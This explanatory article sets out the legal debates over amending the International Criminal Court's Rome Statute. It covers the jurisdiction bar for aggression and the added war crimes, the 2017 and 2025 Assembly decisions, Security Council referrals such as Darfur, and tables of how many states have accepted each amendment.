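### The case for the narrow view

Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had argued the opposite in March 2017, relying mainly on the text. They said that the jurisdiction bar in paragraph 5 has no exception for aggression, and that the Kampala resolution refers to the whole paragraph. The members therefore could not use the paragraph's first sentence to bring the amendments into force and then ignore the second. Article 5(2) did not free the members from the amendment rules either, because it required them to adopt the provision on aggression "in accordance with articles 121 and 123".

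Dapo Akande, a professor of international law at Oxford, adds a good answer to the argument from Article 12(1) in ICC Forum's *An Analysis of why the ICC does not have Jurisdiction*. Every member also accepted jurisdiction over war crimes when it joined. Yet when the Kampala conference added the use of poison and expanding bullets in civil wars to the list of war crimes, the members agreed that the bar applied. The bar can therefore still apply to a crime that has been in Article 5 since 1998.

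The six governments also objected to the idea that states had consented in advance. In 1998 aggression had no definition, so a state joining the Court could not know what it was accepting. If the wide view were right, some 30 ratifications and a decision of the Assembly would have been enough to expose the leaders of almost every member to prosecution, a procedure that Article 121 does not provide. Some delegations also worried that a country whose parliament had never approved the amendments might have no law under which to try its own leaders for aggression, and so no way to keep the case from the Court.

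Akande thinks the opt-out still has two uses on the narrow view. First, a state might ratify to help reach the 30 acceptances required for Security Council referrals, while opting out of cases that begin in any other way. Second, a state that ratifies and then opts out protects its own leaders, while the Court can still try the leaders of another accepting member that attacks it. Both explanations assume that the state ratifies, so they do less to explain why the Kampala resolution mentions opting out before ratification, although Akande reads that passage as describing a state that intends to do both.

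Akande's remaining argument is that judges can convict a leader of aggression only if they first find that the leader's state committed an act of aggression. That raises the principle against judging a state without its consent, named after the International Court of Justice's 1954 *Monetary Gold* case. This makes consent more important for aggression than for genocide, though it does not settle how a state must give it. Supporters of the wide view could reply that B consented by joining the Court and choosing not to opt out.

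The narrow view is stronger on the text alone. The wide view gives a more believable account of what many negotiators thought they had agreed in Kampala, but the law of treaties puts the words and their context ahead of the negotiating history. The conference also could not take away a right that Article 121(5) had given to members that never ratified the Kampala amendments. The wide view depends heavily on the claim that Article 5(2) authorised the conference to do so.

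Liechtenstein suggested that a worried government could avoid the argument by notifying the Registrar that it did not accept jurisdiction over aggression. Kenya had done so in 2015, although it had not ratified the amendments. The other side replied that requiring a state to opt out presumes consent the state never gave, and that in some countries the declaration might need parliamentary approval.

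### The night of 14 December 2017

The disagreement became urgent because the members still had to activate the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, a decision that needed consensus or 82 votes at the time. All of them said they wanted to do so. In October 2017, France and the United Kingdom proposed a paragraph confirming the narrow view and said they would not join a consensus without it. Palestine responded with a paragraph quoting the opt-out clause. Switzerland proposed activating the jurisdiction without mentioning the dispute, which would have left the judges to settle it. More than 30 delegations supported this proposal.

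Claus Kreß, a Cologne law professor who had advised the German delegation and supported the wide view, describes that December's negotiations in New York in *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression* (2018). He and Akande disagreed about the law but drafted a compromise together. Under it, any member could tell the Registrar that it held the narrow view, and the judges would treat that statement as an opt-out if they later adopted the wide view. Brazil, Portugal and New Zealand suggested a list of states whose nationals and territory would be exempt from the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. Either proposal would have protected the worried governments without requiring the others to give up their legal position.

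France and the United Kingdom refused both. The other members could have tried to outvote them, but few wanted to start the Court's work on such a sensitive crime by defeating two of its most powerful members. In the last hours, two vice-presidents of the Assembly put forward a text that gave France and the United Kingdom what they wanted. Its second paragraph confirms that the Court shall not exercise jurisdiction over aggression committed by a national or on the territory of a member that has not accepted the amendments, unless the Security Council has referred the situation. The third paragraph reaffirms the independence of the judges.

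France then asked to move the sentence on the judges' independence into the preamble, and Switzerland objected. For a moment it looked as if the whole decision might fail over this. France and the United Kingdom then accepted the sentence where it was, and the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus at about 12:40 a.m. on 15 December.

Legal aid observers reported in the Public International Law and Policy Group's *ASP Plenary Meetings* (2018) that no state that spoke was happy with the text. Liechtenstein joined the consensus but declared straight afterwards that the Court "must and will apply the law contained in the Kampala amendments", by which it meant the opt-out. Canada's position surprised Kreß most, because Canada had helped Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland prepare the compromise in Kampala. Kreß also thought the other side's fear of leaving the question to the judges confirmed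 that the wide view was strong. That does not follow, because a government can be confident of its legal position and still not want to risk its prime minister's freedom on it.

### Whether the resolution binds the judges

The 2017 resolution, which the members adopted by consensus, looks like a later agreement about the meaning of the Statute. The Vienna Convention requires judges to consider such agreements. If the resolution is one, it has more or less settled the dispute.

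Akande supports the narrow view but does not think the resolution settles it. Consensus means only that no state blocked the decision. The International Law Commission has said that this need not amount to agreement on the substance, and several member states rejected the interpretation immediately after letting it pass. Other member states were absent. Even a genuine agreement might not bind the judges, because the Convention requires them only to take it into account. The Commission once said that judges must read such agreements into the treaty, but more recently it has said that judges must give them appropriate weight but need not treat them as binding.

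The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2014 case on Japanese whaling. It refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions as an agreed interpretation where Japan had not supported them, but accepted that resolutions adopted by consensus "may be relevant". Akande gives the 2017 resolution at least this much weight. Judges at the International Criminal Court can use it to confirm a meaning they have reached from the text, or to resolve an ambiguity.

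Kreß, who comes to the question from the other side, regards the paragraph on judicial independence as a symbolic concession that states the obvious, since the Assembly cannot take the place of the Court in applying the law. On the wide view, the paragraph confirming the narrow view came close to amending the Kampala amendments, which the members could not properly do by resolution. Kreß wonders whether France and the United Kingdom would have been safer with the compromise he drafted with Akande. Under it, a statement to the Registrar would have counted as an opt-out, and both views recognise opt-outs.

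The judges are free to decide the point, but they would probably follow the narrow view. The text favors it, and B's president would be hard to convict because he could cite a resolution in which the members confirmed that the Court would not try someone in his position. As of July 2025, no case had tested the point because the Court had not opened any investigation into aggression.

### The harmonisation proposal

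The Kampala conference had also decided that members would review the aggression amendments seven years after the Court's jurisdiction over the crime began. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu used the review to propose changing the rules. They submitted their text to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025, and the Assembly held a special session on it in New York from 7 to 9 July.

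The proposal would replace Article 15 bis(4) and (5). The Court could try aggression if either the state where it took place or the accused's own state had accepted the aggression amendments. The opt-out and the exemption for non-members would disappear. The president of B, or of a non-member, could stand trial for invading A. A state that had not accepted the amendments could also accept jurisdiction by filing a declaration with the Registrar, as Ukraine did for other crimes before it joined.

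The rules for aggression would still be slightly narrower than those for the Court's other crimes. If neither the attacker nor the victim had accepted the aggression amendments or made a declaration, membership of the Court would not give it jurisdiction. The change would matter most for attacks by non-members, which the Court cannot prosecute without a Security Council referral. Because of this limit, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in June 2025 to set up a separate tribunal for Russia's aggression.

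The sponsors faced the old question of which amendment rule applied. Article 15 bis is not among the articles named in Article 121(5), and the proposal changes the Court's jurisdiction but not the definition of the crime. Several members therefore thought the general rule in Article 121(4) applied. That rule would require 110 acceptances, more than twice as many as the Kampala amendments had received in 15 years. If the proposal reached that number, it would bind members that had never accepted the definition of aggression. According to the Assembly of States Parties, some delegations thought this would make it virtually impossible for the Court to proceed.

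Liechtenstein submitted a draft resolution that avoided naming either paragraph. It copied the rule on when amendments to the crimes enter into force but left out the jurisdiction bar. Members that had already accepted the Kampala amendments would keep the old conditions until they accepted the new ones, and other members could accept both together.

Leaving out the bar would have reopened the 2017 argument. By Akande's reasoning, an amendment cannot remove B's protection under Article 121(5) unless B accepts it. The judges might then conclude that the new rule let the Court try leaders of non-members, whom the bar does not mention, but not leaders of members that had refused the amendment. A non-member's president could stand trial for invading A, while B's president could not be tried for doing the same.

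Some delegations thought the Assembly could avoid this by designing its own procedure, as the Kampala conference had done. Others replied that only a decision by consensus could count as an agreement on what the Statute means. Requiring consensus would let any opponent block the sponsors.

### The rival draft and the postponement to 2029

Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom submitted their own draft on 27 June 2025, ten days before the session. They wanted more time for discussion, and proposed to hold a Review Conference only after two-thirds of the members had ratified the Kampala amendments, a figure they left in brackets for negotiation. Two-thirds is 84 states, and 48 had ratified at the time. At the average pace since 2010, the other 36 would take until about 2036. The Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* reports that the final version of the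 draft limited the wait to seven years. A committee would study ways to strengthen the Court's jurisdiction in the meantime.

The five governments said the members did not agree and could not resolve such a complex question in three days. They were also concerned about changes to national law. Supporters of harmonisation complained that the rival text had arrived too late for their experts to study it. The United States, attending as an observer, threatened at the session to take further action against the Court unless it dropped its cases against Americans and Israelis.

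The proposal had considerable support. Thirty-seven members, most of them European, belonged to a group of friends of harmonisation. The group included Denmark and Poland, which had defended the narrow view in 2017. These positions are consistent because a government can believe that the present rules protect non-accepting members and still want to change them. Norway, another defender of the narrow view, told the session that it was preparing a bill to ratify the Kampala amendments.

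The Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression (GIPA) blames the five governments for blocking the proposal. GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session* says the majority of members present supported the change and describes the result as a huge disappointment to them. A majority of those present might still have fallen short of the 84 votes needed for adoption.

On 9 July, the members agreed by consensus to postpone a decision. The Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) commits them to strengthening the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, but not necessarily by harmonisation. They will meet for up to two days in 2027 to take stock, then hold another special session of up to five days in 2029 to consider the proposal along with "other possible routes". Until then, a subgroup of the Working Group on Amendments is to continue the discussions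 and report to the Assembly every year.

GIPA's *Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Amendments* (2026) reports that the subgroup heard from two of the institute's members on 23 April 2026. Kreß spoke about the definition of aggression and the conditions for jurisdiction, and the law professor Jennifer Trahan spoke about the separate roles of the Court and the Security Council.

The members planned both future meetings for New York, where American sanctions and visa restrictions could again keep people from attending. The Assembly's president said that moving the 2026 session to The Hague set no precedent, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

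## Non-member states and Security Council referrals

The jurisdiction bar in Article 121(5) protects "a State Party which has not accepted the amendment". It does not mention non-member states, so on a literal reading they have less protection from the Court's jurisdiction over a new crime than members that have not accepted the amendment.

Suppose country A is a member of the Court that has accepted the 2017 amendment on blinding lasers, country B is a member that has not, and country N is not a member. If a soldier from B uses such a laser in A, the Court cannot try him for that crime because B has not accepted the amendment. This bar does not apply to a soldier from N who does the same thing, and the Court can try him because the crime took place on A's territory.

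N could avoid this by joining the Court and declining the amendment. The Court could then not try N's soldiers on the laser charge, but it could try them for the Statute's original crimes wherever they committed them.

Some lawyers defend the difference as a privilege of membership. Kreß and von Holtzendorff treat it as unfair discrimination against non-members, and report that most of the states that favoured the usual reading of the bar were uncomfortable with it too. Reisinger Coracini's narrower reading removes the difference by treating a member that refuses an amendment like a non-member, so the Court could try both soldiers. The members instead extended the protection to non-members, so the Court could try neither soldier.

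### The Kampala understanding

Resolution RC/Res.5 added the use of poison, gas and expanding bullets in civil wars to the list of war crimes. The second paragraph of its preamble repeats the jurisdiction bar and confirms the members' understanding that the same principle applies to "States that are not parties to the Statute". The text is in the ICC Review Conference's *Resolutions and Declarations adopted by the Review Conference* (2010).

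The paragraph was one of the last parts of the resolution that delegates settled. The ICC Review Conference's *Report of the Working Group on other amendments* (2010) records that they approved the draft on 4 June but left this paragraph for further discussion, because the choice of amendment procedure depended on the talks about aggression. On 9 June, a compromise paper in those talks proposed exempting non-members from the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. The conference adopted the weapons resolution on 10 June and the aggression amendments, with their own exemption for non-members, on 11 June.

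The understanding covers only "this amendment", so the members have to repeat it for each new amendment they want it to cover. They did so in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017), on biological weapons, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers. Belgium had based its draft on the 2010 resolution, and the wording is almost identical. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Résolution pour les amendements de l’article 8 du Statut de Rome* (2019), on starvation in civil wars, follows the same model in its opening paragraphs and also appears to keep the understanding. The understanding would not apply to an amendment on ecocide unless the members wrote it into the new resolution.

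The 2010 and 2017 resolutions also confirm that a state joining the Court later may decide whether to accept these amendments, which settles for these amendments a question the Statute leaves open. The 2017 resolution adds that a state may accept any of its three amendments without the others, so a country could accept the amendment on laser weapons but not the one on biological weapons.

### Nine combinations of nationality and place

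The table applies both readings to an added crime. It covers cases begun by a member's referral or on the Prosecutor's own initiative, where no non-member has accepted jurisdiction by declaration. The third column gives the link to a member under Article 12(2), through the accused's nationality or the territory where the conduct occurred.

| Accused is a national of | Crime takes place in | Link to a member | Literal text | With the Kampala understanding |
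|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting member | Accepting member | Both | Trial possible | Trial possible |
| Accepting member | Non-accepting member | Both | No trial | No trial |
| Accepting member | Non-member | Nationality | Trial possible | No trial |
| Non-accepting member | Accepting member | Both | No trial | No trial |
| Non-accepting member | Non-accepting member | Both | No trial | No trial |
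| Non-accepting member | Non-member | Nationality | No trial | No trial |
| Non-member | Accepting member | Territory | Trial possible | No trial |
| Non-member | Non-accepting member | Territory | No trial | No trial |
| Non-member | Non-member | None | No trial | No trial |

The Court could try one of the original crimes in every case except the last, because any link to a member state is enough. It could try an added crime in three of the cases under the literal text, but in only one under the Kampala understanding.

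The understanding protects more people than one might expect from its purpose. It covers N's soldiers in A, but also A's soldiers when they fight in N, because the bar also applies to crimes committed on a non-accepting state's territory. If A sends troops to a war in N and they use blinding lasers there, the Court cannot try them, even though A has accepted the amendment and N has never asked for this protection. The Court also cannot try a volunteer from A who uses poison gas in N's civil war.

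About 70 members of the United Nations do not belong to the Court. If 40 of the Court's members had accepted an amendment, the literal text of Article 121(5) would cover 7,200 pairings of a suspect's nationality with the place of the crime, and the Kampala understanding would reduce that to 1,600. In practice, the difference between the two readings matters mainly for foreign fighters and wars between states.

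### Whether judges would follow a preamble

A state that deposits its acceptance accepts the three new lines for Article 8 in the annex to the 2010 resolution, but not the understanding. Akande makes the general point in *What Exactly was Agreed in Kampala on the Crime of Aggression?* that adopting a text at a conference does not usually create legal obligations for states or for the Court.

A defence lawyer for N's soldier would therefore argue that the understanding is an agreement between the members on how to read Article 121(5), so judges must take it into account. The members adopted the understanding by consensus, together with the amendment it concerns, and adopted it again seven years later. Every government that has accepted one of these amendments could read the understanding first. Writing about the aggression resolution, Manson thinks that adoption by consensus "must carry a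 particular significance" for judges, and the lawyer could make the same argument here.

The understanding contradicts the text it is supposed to explain. "State Party" is not an ambiguous term, and Article 12(2) gives the Court jurisdiction over a crime in A whatever the nationality of the accused. In the dispute over aggression, by contrast, the members' 2017 resolution agreed with the text, so judges could use it to confirm a result they had already reached. A prosecutor could argue that the members had in effect amended Article 12, and such an amendment requires 110 acceptances. The exemption is, after all, a small version of the one the United States now wants for the original crimes.

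The prosecutor could also argue that the same conference knew how to write a binding exemption for non-members, because it put one for aggression into the Statute itself, in Article 15 bis(5). The defence could answer that the two texts reflect a single policy towards non-members. But Article 15 bis(10) preserves the separate jurisdiction rules for the other crimes, so the exemption for aggression does not apply to them.

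The prosecutor has the better case on the text alone. But the judges might hesitate to convict a foreign soldier after the members had twice announced that the Court would not try people in his position. They would have more reason to hesitate over the 2017 weapons than over poison. The 2010 resolution describes the use of poison and gas in civil wars as a violation of customary international law, which binds N whether or not it joins the Court. Belgium removed a similar statement from its 2017 draft because, as the Assembly of States Parties recorded, the members did not agree that all the new crimes violated customary law. N's soldier could argue that the prohibition on lasers came from treaties his country had never joined.

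### Whether a Security Council referral lifts the bar

When the Security Council refers a situation, the Court does not need the link to a member state that Article 12(2) otherwise requires. It is less certain whether a referral also lifts the jurisdiction bar in Article 121(5), because that provision makes no exception for referrals.

If the Council referred the use of lasers in B, a member that has not accepted the amendment, Article 121(5) would on its face bar the Court from exercising jurisdiction. The article's literal text contains no such bar for the use of lasers by N's army in N, because N is not a member. The obstacle in that case would come from the Kampala understanding, which treats non-members like members that have not accepted the amendment.

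Akande set out the case for including added crimes about ten years before the war in Sudan made the question urgent. He was considering a possible referral of Syria and charges for chemical weapons under the 2010 amendment. Just Security's *Does the ICC Have Jurisdiction Over the Starvation War Crime in Sudan?* (2024) summarises his four arguments:

- An adopted amendment becomes part of the Statute, even though its effect on particular members depends on ratification.
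- Referrals exist to create jurisdiction where a state has not consented. A state that has not consented to the original crimes is in the same position as one that has not consented to the added ones, so a referral should bring in both.
- The Statute allows referrals for aggression, and it would be inconsistent to treat other amendments differently.
- The bar was meant to put members that refuse an amendment on a level with non-members, and non-members have no protection from referrals.

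The argument about consent is the most persuasive. The bar covers crimes committed by a state's nationals or on its territory, the same two links that Article 12(2) uses, and Kreß and von Holtzendorff suggest that the bar's drafters had that article in mind. If so, the bar should apply only where Article 12(2) does, and therefore not to Security Council referrals.

The argument that adoption makes an amendment part of the Statute needs more care, because adoption alone binds no one. The fact that the laser amendment is not in force for N does not by itself prevent the Court from applying it there, because the Court can apply the Statute in N after a referral even though the Statute as a whole is not in force for N.

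Opponents can rely on the plain words "shall not exercise its jurisdiction", which apply to every kind of case. They can also argue that the Council cannot give the Court powers that the Statute withholds. The Council can impose duties on states under the UN Charter, but the Court is a separate organisation created by its own treaty. Some lawyers cited in *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* took this view of Article 124, which lets a state opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. They thought a referral could not override the opt-out because the Council had no power to extend the Court's jurisdiction. A resolution expressly naming the laser crime would make the Council's intention clear, but it would not overcome this objection.

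Akande's view is still more likely to succeed, and the Just Security article reaches the same conclusion for a referral made after the amendment. Under the opposite view, a government could avoid prosecution for the added crimes by refusing to accept them, even when the Council had decided that the government's conduct threatened international peace.

### Darfur and the starvation amendment

Sudan is a harder case because the referral came before the amendment. The Council referred the situation in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2005. Sudan is not a member of the Court. A 2019 amendment added the crime of starving civilians in a civil war, and it took effect for the first states in 2021. A new civil war began in 2023 between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that had been the army's ally.

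In February 2024 the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, promised to block humanitarian access to areas under the group's control, including the Darfur cities of Nyala and El Geneina. The Court told the Security Council that survivors in Darfur have described deliberate starvation by both sides, according to the Daily Herald's *ICC cites evidence of 'war crimes' in Sudan's Darfur*.

A starvation charge would first have to fit within the Security Council's earlier referral of Darfur. The Prosecutor has said that this referral still covers new crimes there. In Libya, the other country the Council has referred, the judges issued a warrant for conduct about five years after the referral because the conduct was connected to the same conflict. The Darfur referral does not cover the rest of Sudan, so it would not include starvation entirely in Khartoum.

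The judges would then have to decide whether the referral covered a crime that was not in the Statute in 2005. The argument for including it is that the Council refers situations and does not choose crimes, so the Court should apply the list of crimes in force when the conduct takes place. Applying the amendment would not be retroactive, since the starvation came years after it took effect.

However, lawyers often describe a referral as treating the state like a member for the events in question. On that view, Sudan should have the same choice as a state that had joined in 2005, which could have refused the 2019 amendment. The Council ordered Sudan to "cooperate fully" with the Court, but members have the same duty under Article 86 and can still refuse amendments.

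The Just Security article replies that Sudan was never really like a member, because it did not consent to the Court's jurisdiction and cannot end it by withdrawing. On this view, since the referral has lasted this long without Sudan's consent, applying new crimes is a small further step. The same reasoning could as easily support Sudan, because a state that cannot leave has a stronger complaint when other governments keep adding crimes. The article acknowledges that "forever referrals" harm the Court's legitimacy, and suggests that a broad group of members could add their own referrals as a sign of support. Those referrals would not themselves give the Court jurisdiction, because a member's referral cannot supply the links that Article 12 requires.

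The Prosecutor may be able to avoid the question by charging an older crime. Deliberate mass starvation can amount to extermination, a crime against humanity in the original 1998 Statute, or to another inhumane act if the Prosecutor cannot prove deaths. If its purpose is to destroy an ethnic group, it can be genocide. These charges are available because the older crimes overlap with starvation. The Prosecutor would not have this option in a referral involving a new crime that had no counterpart in the original Statute.

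### Article 15 ter and the veto

The members dealt with Security Council referrals for aggression in a separate article, Article 15 ter, which omits both the opt-out for members and the exemption for non-members. Under an understanding attached to the amendments, the Court has jurisdiction in these cases "irrespective of whether the State concerned has accepted" it.

The Court could therefore try N's president if the Council referred N's invasion of A, but not if A referred it. The Council would not have to decide first that N had committed aggression, and if it did, the judges would still have to reach their own conclusion. According to Kreß and von Holtzendorff, everyone in the working group that prepared the amendments accepted that Council referrals needed no state's consent, though they disagreed about nearly everything else concerning consent.

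The war-crimes amendments have no equivalent of Article 15 ter. An opponent of referrals could argue that the members would not have needed that article if referrals already overrode the bar. But aggression needed its own article because the members attached special conditions to it. Article 15 ter(5) also leaves the jurisdiction rules for other crimes unchanged, which weakens both this argument and Akande's appeal to consistency.

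The legal question matters only if the Council agrees to a referral, which needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, China and Russia are permanent members of the Council but do not belong to the Court, and each can veto a referral that would expose its own officials or those of an ally. France and the United Kingdom can also veto referrals, but they belong to the Court, and a veto cannot stop cases that begin in other ways. In May 2014, Russia and China vetoed the Syrian referral that Akande had in mind.

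The Council has referred only two situations to the Court, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Both referrals came before any amendment to the crimes had taken effect, so charging someone with an added crime in either place would raise problems of both timing and consent.

### One-off acceptance by a non-member

ECCHR (2025), a human rights law organisation in Berlin, explains that once a non-member lodges a declaration under Article 12(3), the Court can exercise jurisdiction within the declaration's scope under the same conditions as for a member.

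A non-member state cannot use a declaration to select only the charges that suit it. Article 12(3) refers to "the crime in question", but *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* notes that the chairman of the committee that drafted the Statute called this an error for "situation". Rule 44 of the Court's procedural rules corrected the problem, so a declaration about a war covers all the relevant crimes in Article 5, whichever side committed them.

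It is not clear whether those crimes include the ones added by amendment. The reference to Article 5 suggests they do, because Article 5 lists war crimes and the amendments define more of them. But a member can accept the Court's general jurisdiction and still refuse the laser amendment, and a non-member should not have to accept more jurisdiction than a member does. N could avoid this uncertainty by naming the amendment in its declaration.

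If N did so, it would be in much the same position as an accepting member for that war. Even with the Kampala understanding, the Court could try N's soldiers for using lasers in N or A, and A's soldiers for using them in N. The bar would still prevent the Court from trying soldiers from B.

The declaration would help N less if its attacker were another non-member. Suppose country P, also outside the Court, invades N, and P's troops kill prisoners and use blinding lasers. N's declaration allows the Court to try them for killing the prisoners, because that is an original crime and took place on N's territory. On the literal text, the Court could also try them for using the lasers, but under the Kampala understanding it could not, because P has not accepted the amendment and its nationals have the same protection as B's.

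Article 11 allows a non-member to accept jurisdiction over earlier events by declaration, but the Court could not apply the laser crime to conduct before the amendment took effect for any country. For conduct after that date, the accused could still object that neither his country nor the Court treated the act as a crime within its jurisdiction when he committed it. This objection would be strongest where customary law did not already prohibit the conduct.

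Only a non-member state can use Article 12(3). As a member, B has no express right to accept the laser amendment for a single war, so it would also have to accept it for all future conduct by its own forces.

A non-member state can accept the Court's jurisdiction under Article 12(3), but apparently not for aggression. Article 15 bis(5) exempts non-members from jurisdiction over that crime and makes no exception for those that consent. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Amendments to the Rome Statute* interprets this as a departure from Article 12(3). If that is right, N, a non-member invaded by P, could ask the Court to try P's soldiers for war crimes during the invasion, but could not give it jurisdiction over P's president for starting the war.

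## How many states have accepted each amendment

The members have adopted six amendments on crimes since 2010, and each has been accepted by fewer than half of the 125 members. The table shows how many had accepted each amendment as of mid-2026.

| Amendment | Adopted | First in force | Acceptances | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, gas and expanding bullets in civil wars | 10 June 2010 | 26 September 2012 | 49 | 39% |
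| Aggression | 11 June 2010 | 8 May 2013 | 49 | 39% |
| Biological weapons | 14 December 2017 | 2 April 2020 | 28 to 30 | 22–24% |
| Undetectable fragments | 14 December 2017 | 2 April 2020 | at least 26 | at least 21% |
| Blinding lasers | 14 December 2017 | 2 April 2020 | about 28 | 22% |
| Starvation of civilians in civil wars | 6 December 2019 | 14 October 2021 | 24 or 25 | 19–20% |

An amendment can be in force for only one state. The amendment on undetectable fragments took effect for Luxembourg on 2 April 2020, and for the next eleven weeks it applied to no other country.

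The two totals of 49 come from the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Amendments on the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute* and *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*. Neither total has changed since Seychelles accepted both amendments on 1 July 2025. Niger, one of the 49 states on the aggression list, leaves the Court in June 2027.

The counts for the newer amendments vary slightly between sources. In spring 2026, Overheid.nl listed 27 states for biological weapons and 23 for starvation, while the United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* listed 25 for undetectable fragments. Poland's acceptance in July raised each count by one, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2026) and its companion notices. The Swedish legal site lagen.nu, which copies the Red Cross's treaty database, has higher totals: 30 for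 biological weapons (*Amendment to the Statute of the International Criminal Court, amended article 8*), 28 for lasers and 25 for starvation.

### A fast start, then a plateau

These are the new acceptances in each year, counted from the dates in the Dutch database:

| Year | Poison | Aggression | Biological weapons | Starvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2012 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
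| 2013 | 12 | 10 | – | – |
| 2014 | 5 | 7 | – | – |
| 2015 | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| 2016 | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| 2017 | 4 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2019 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Thirty-two states accepted the aggression amendments in the five years to the end of 2016, or 6.4 a year, and 17 did in the next nine years, or 1.9 a year. The slowdown began just after June 2016, when the amendments reached the 30 acceptances required for the Court to have jurisdiction over the crime. Until then, each new acceptance had brought the crime closer to taking effect.

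The poison amendment had no such target, but states accepted it at almost the same pace because governments usually handled the two together. Of the 44 states that have accepted both, 41 did so on the same day. Much of the poison amendment's early success was probably due to the campaign for the aggression amendment.

Acceptances of the newer amendments did not peak early and, so far, have not levelled off. Six years after adoption, the poison amendment had 30 acceptances, aggression 28, starvation 23 and biological weapons 17. The starvation amendment has gained acceptances faster than the biological weapons amendment partly because it was adopted later. By the time many governments acted on the 2017 amendments, the 2019 starvation amendment was also open for acceptance, and 18 of the 23 states that have accepted both the starvation and biological weapons amendments did so on the same day.

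### Europe accepts, most large states do not

Of the International Criminal Court's 125 members, 33 are in the African group at the United Nations, 19 in the Asia-Pacific group, 20 in the Eastern European group, 28 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, and 25 in a group of Western European and other states that includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The acceptances, with Poland's added, divide like this:

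| Group | Members | Poison | Aggression | Biological weapons | Starvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 33 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 19 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Eastern European | 20 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 28 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Western European and other | 25 | 18 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

A fair number of Latin American states accepted the 2010 amendments, but almost all the states that have accepted the later ones are European. Seychelles is the only African state on the starvation list, and the only Asia-Pacific state is Cyprus, which belongs to that group at the UN. On these lists, 71 of the 125 members have not accepted any amendment on crimes.

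Large states are also underrepresented. Of the ten member states with the biggest economies, only Germany, Italy and Spain have accepted the aggression amendments. Germany accepted both 2010 amendments in June 2013, and the 2017 and 2019 amendments in September 2023. The Netherlands accepted both 2010 amendments in September 2016, the 2017 weapons amendments in April 2020, and the 2019 starvation amendment that December.

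The United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia are not on any of the lists of states that have accepted the amendments on crimes. France did accept the deletion of Article 124 in 2018, according to the Dutch treaty database, so it can get a Rome Statute amendment through its own procedures when it wants to.

### Why even easy amendments take years

Opposition does not explain most of the delay, since even states that proposed amendments have taken years to accept them. Belgium proposed the 2017 weapons amendments but did not accept them until June 2024, six and a half years after the Assembly adopted them. Switzerland took almost three years to accept its own amendment on starvation, which had hardly any critics. Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute’s Flawed Amendment Regime* (2019) attributed the crime's absence from the rules on civil wars to reasons that seemed "largely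 accidental", and welcomed the change while criticising the way amendments work.

Ireland accepted the aggression amendments in September 2018 but has not accepted those on poison, biological weapons or blinding lasers, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Ireland and the Rome Statute*. Since Ireland accepted a crime that could put a prime minister on trial, it seems unlikely to object to banning blinding lasers. Probably nobody has made the weapons amendments a priority.

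Ratification is slow partly because it takes parliamentary time. Spain could not ratify the four amendments adopted in 2017 and 2019 until its parliament passed an organic law, a type of statute that needs an absolute majority in the lower house. Eduardo González reported in The Diplomat in Spain that a single law covered all four. Spain deposited its ratifications on 17 October 2025, nearly eight years after the Assembly adopted the three 2017 amendments.

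A government facing that much work for each amendment has good reason to wait and accept several together. Poland accepted the two 2010 amendments in September 2014 and no others until 8 July 2026, when it accepted the deletion of Article 124, the three 2017 amendments and the one on starvation. Ukraine included the amendments in the package of laws it used to join the Court, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Ukraine becomes the 125th State Party to the ICC Rome Statute*.

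Governments also have to check their own criminal law. The Statute does not require members to copy its crimes into national law, but a state with no matching offence may be unable to prosecute a case itself, and so unable to keep the case from going to the Court. crimeofaggression.info's *Status of Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments* (2025) lists 15 of the 49 accepting states as having put the Kampala definition of aggression into national law, and another four as having older laws that overlap with it. The other 30 apparently had neither. States can therefore accept an amendment without changing national law first, though careful governments often delay acceptance until they have changed it.

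Even the amendment on poison and bullets raised a practical difficulty, because police forces use expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and so are less likely to pass through a hostage-taker and hit the hostage. The amendment applies only to armed conflict, but the Czech Republic and New Zealand attached declarations to their acceptances saying that it does not prohibit such bullets in law enforcement.

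Governments also face little pressure to accept an amendment. Article 121 sets no deadline, and a country at peace gains almost nothing in the short term by making it an international crime to starve civilians in a civil war. Ministers who delay will rarely have to explain why.

### Real opposition to aggression

The crime of aggression has the same problems, and it also has determined opponents. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Parliamentarians Demand Progress on the Crime of Aggression* describes the objections governments raised around the 2025 special session. Some think only the Security Council may decide whether an act of aggression has occurred. Others consider the crime too complex for the Court and better left to national courts. Still others fear the definition is so vague that it could cover self-defence or humanitarian intervention. The group replies that national courts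 usually cannot try another country's serving leaders because they have immunity, and that the Council can deadlock, as it did over Ukraine.

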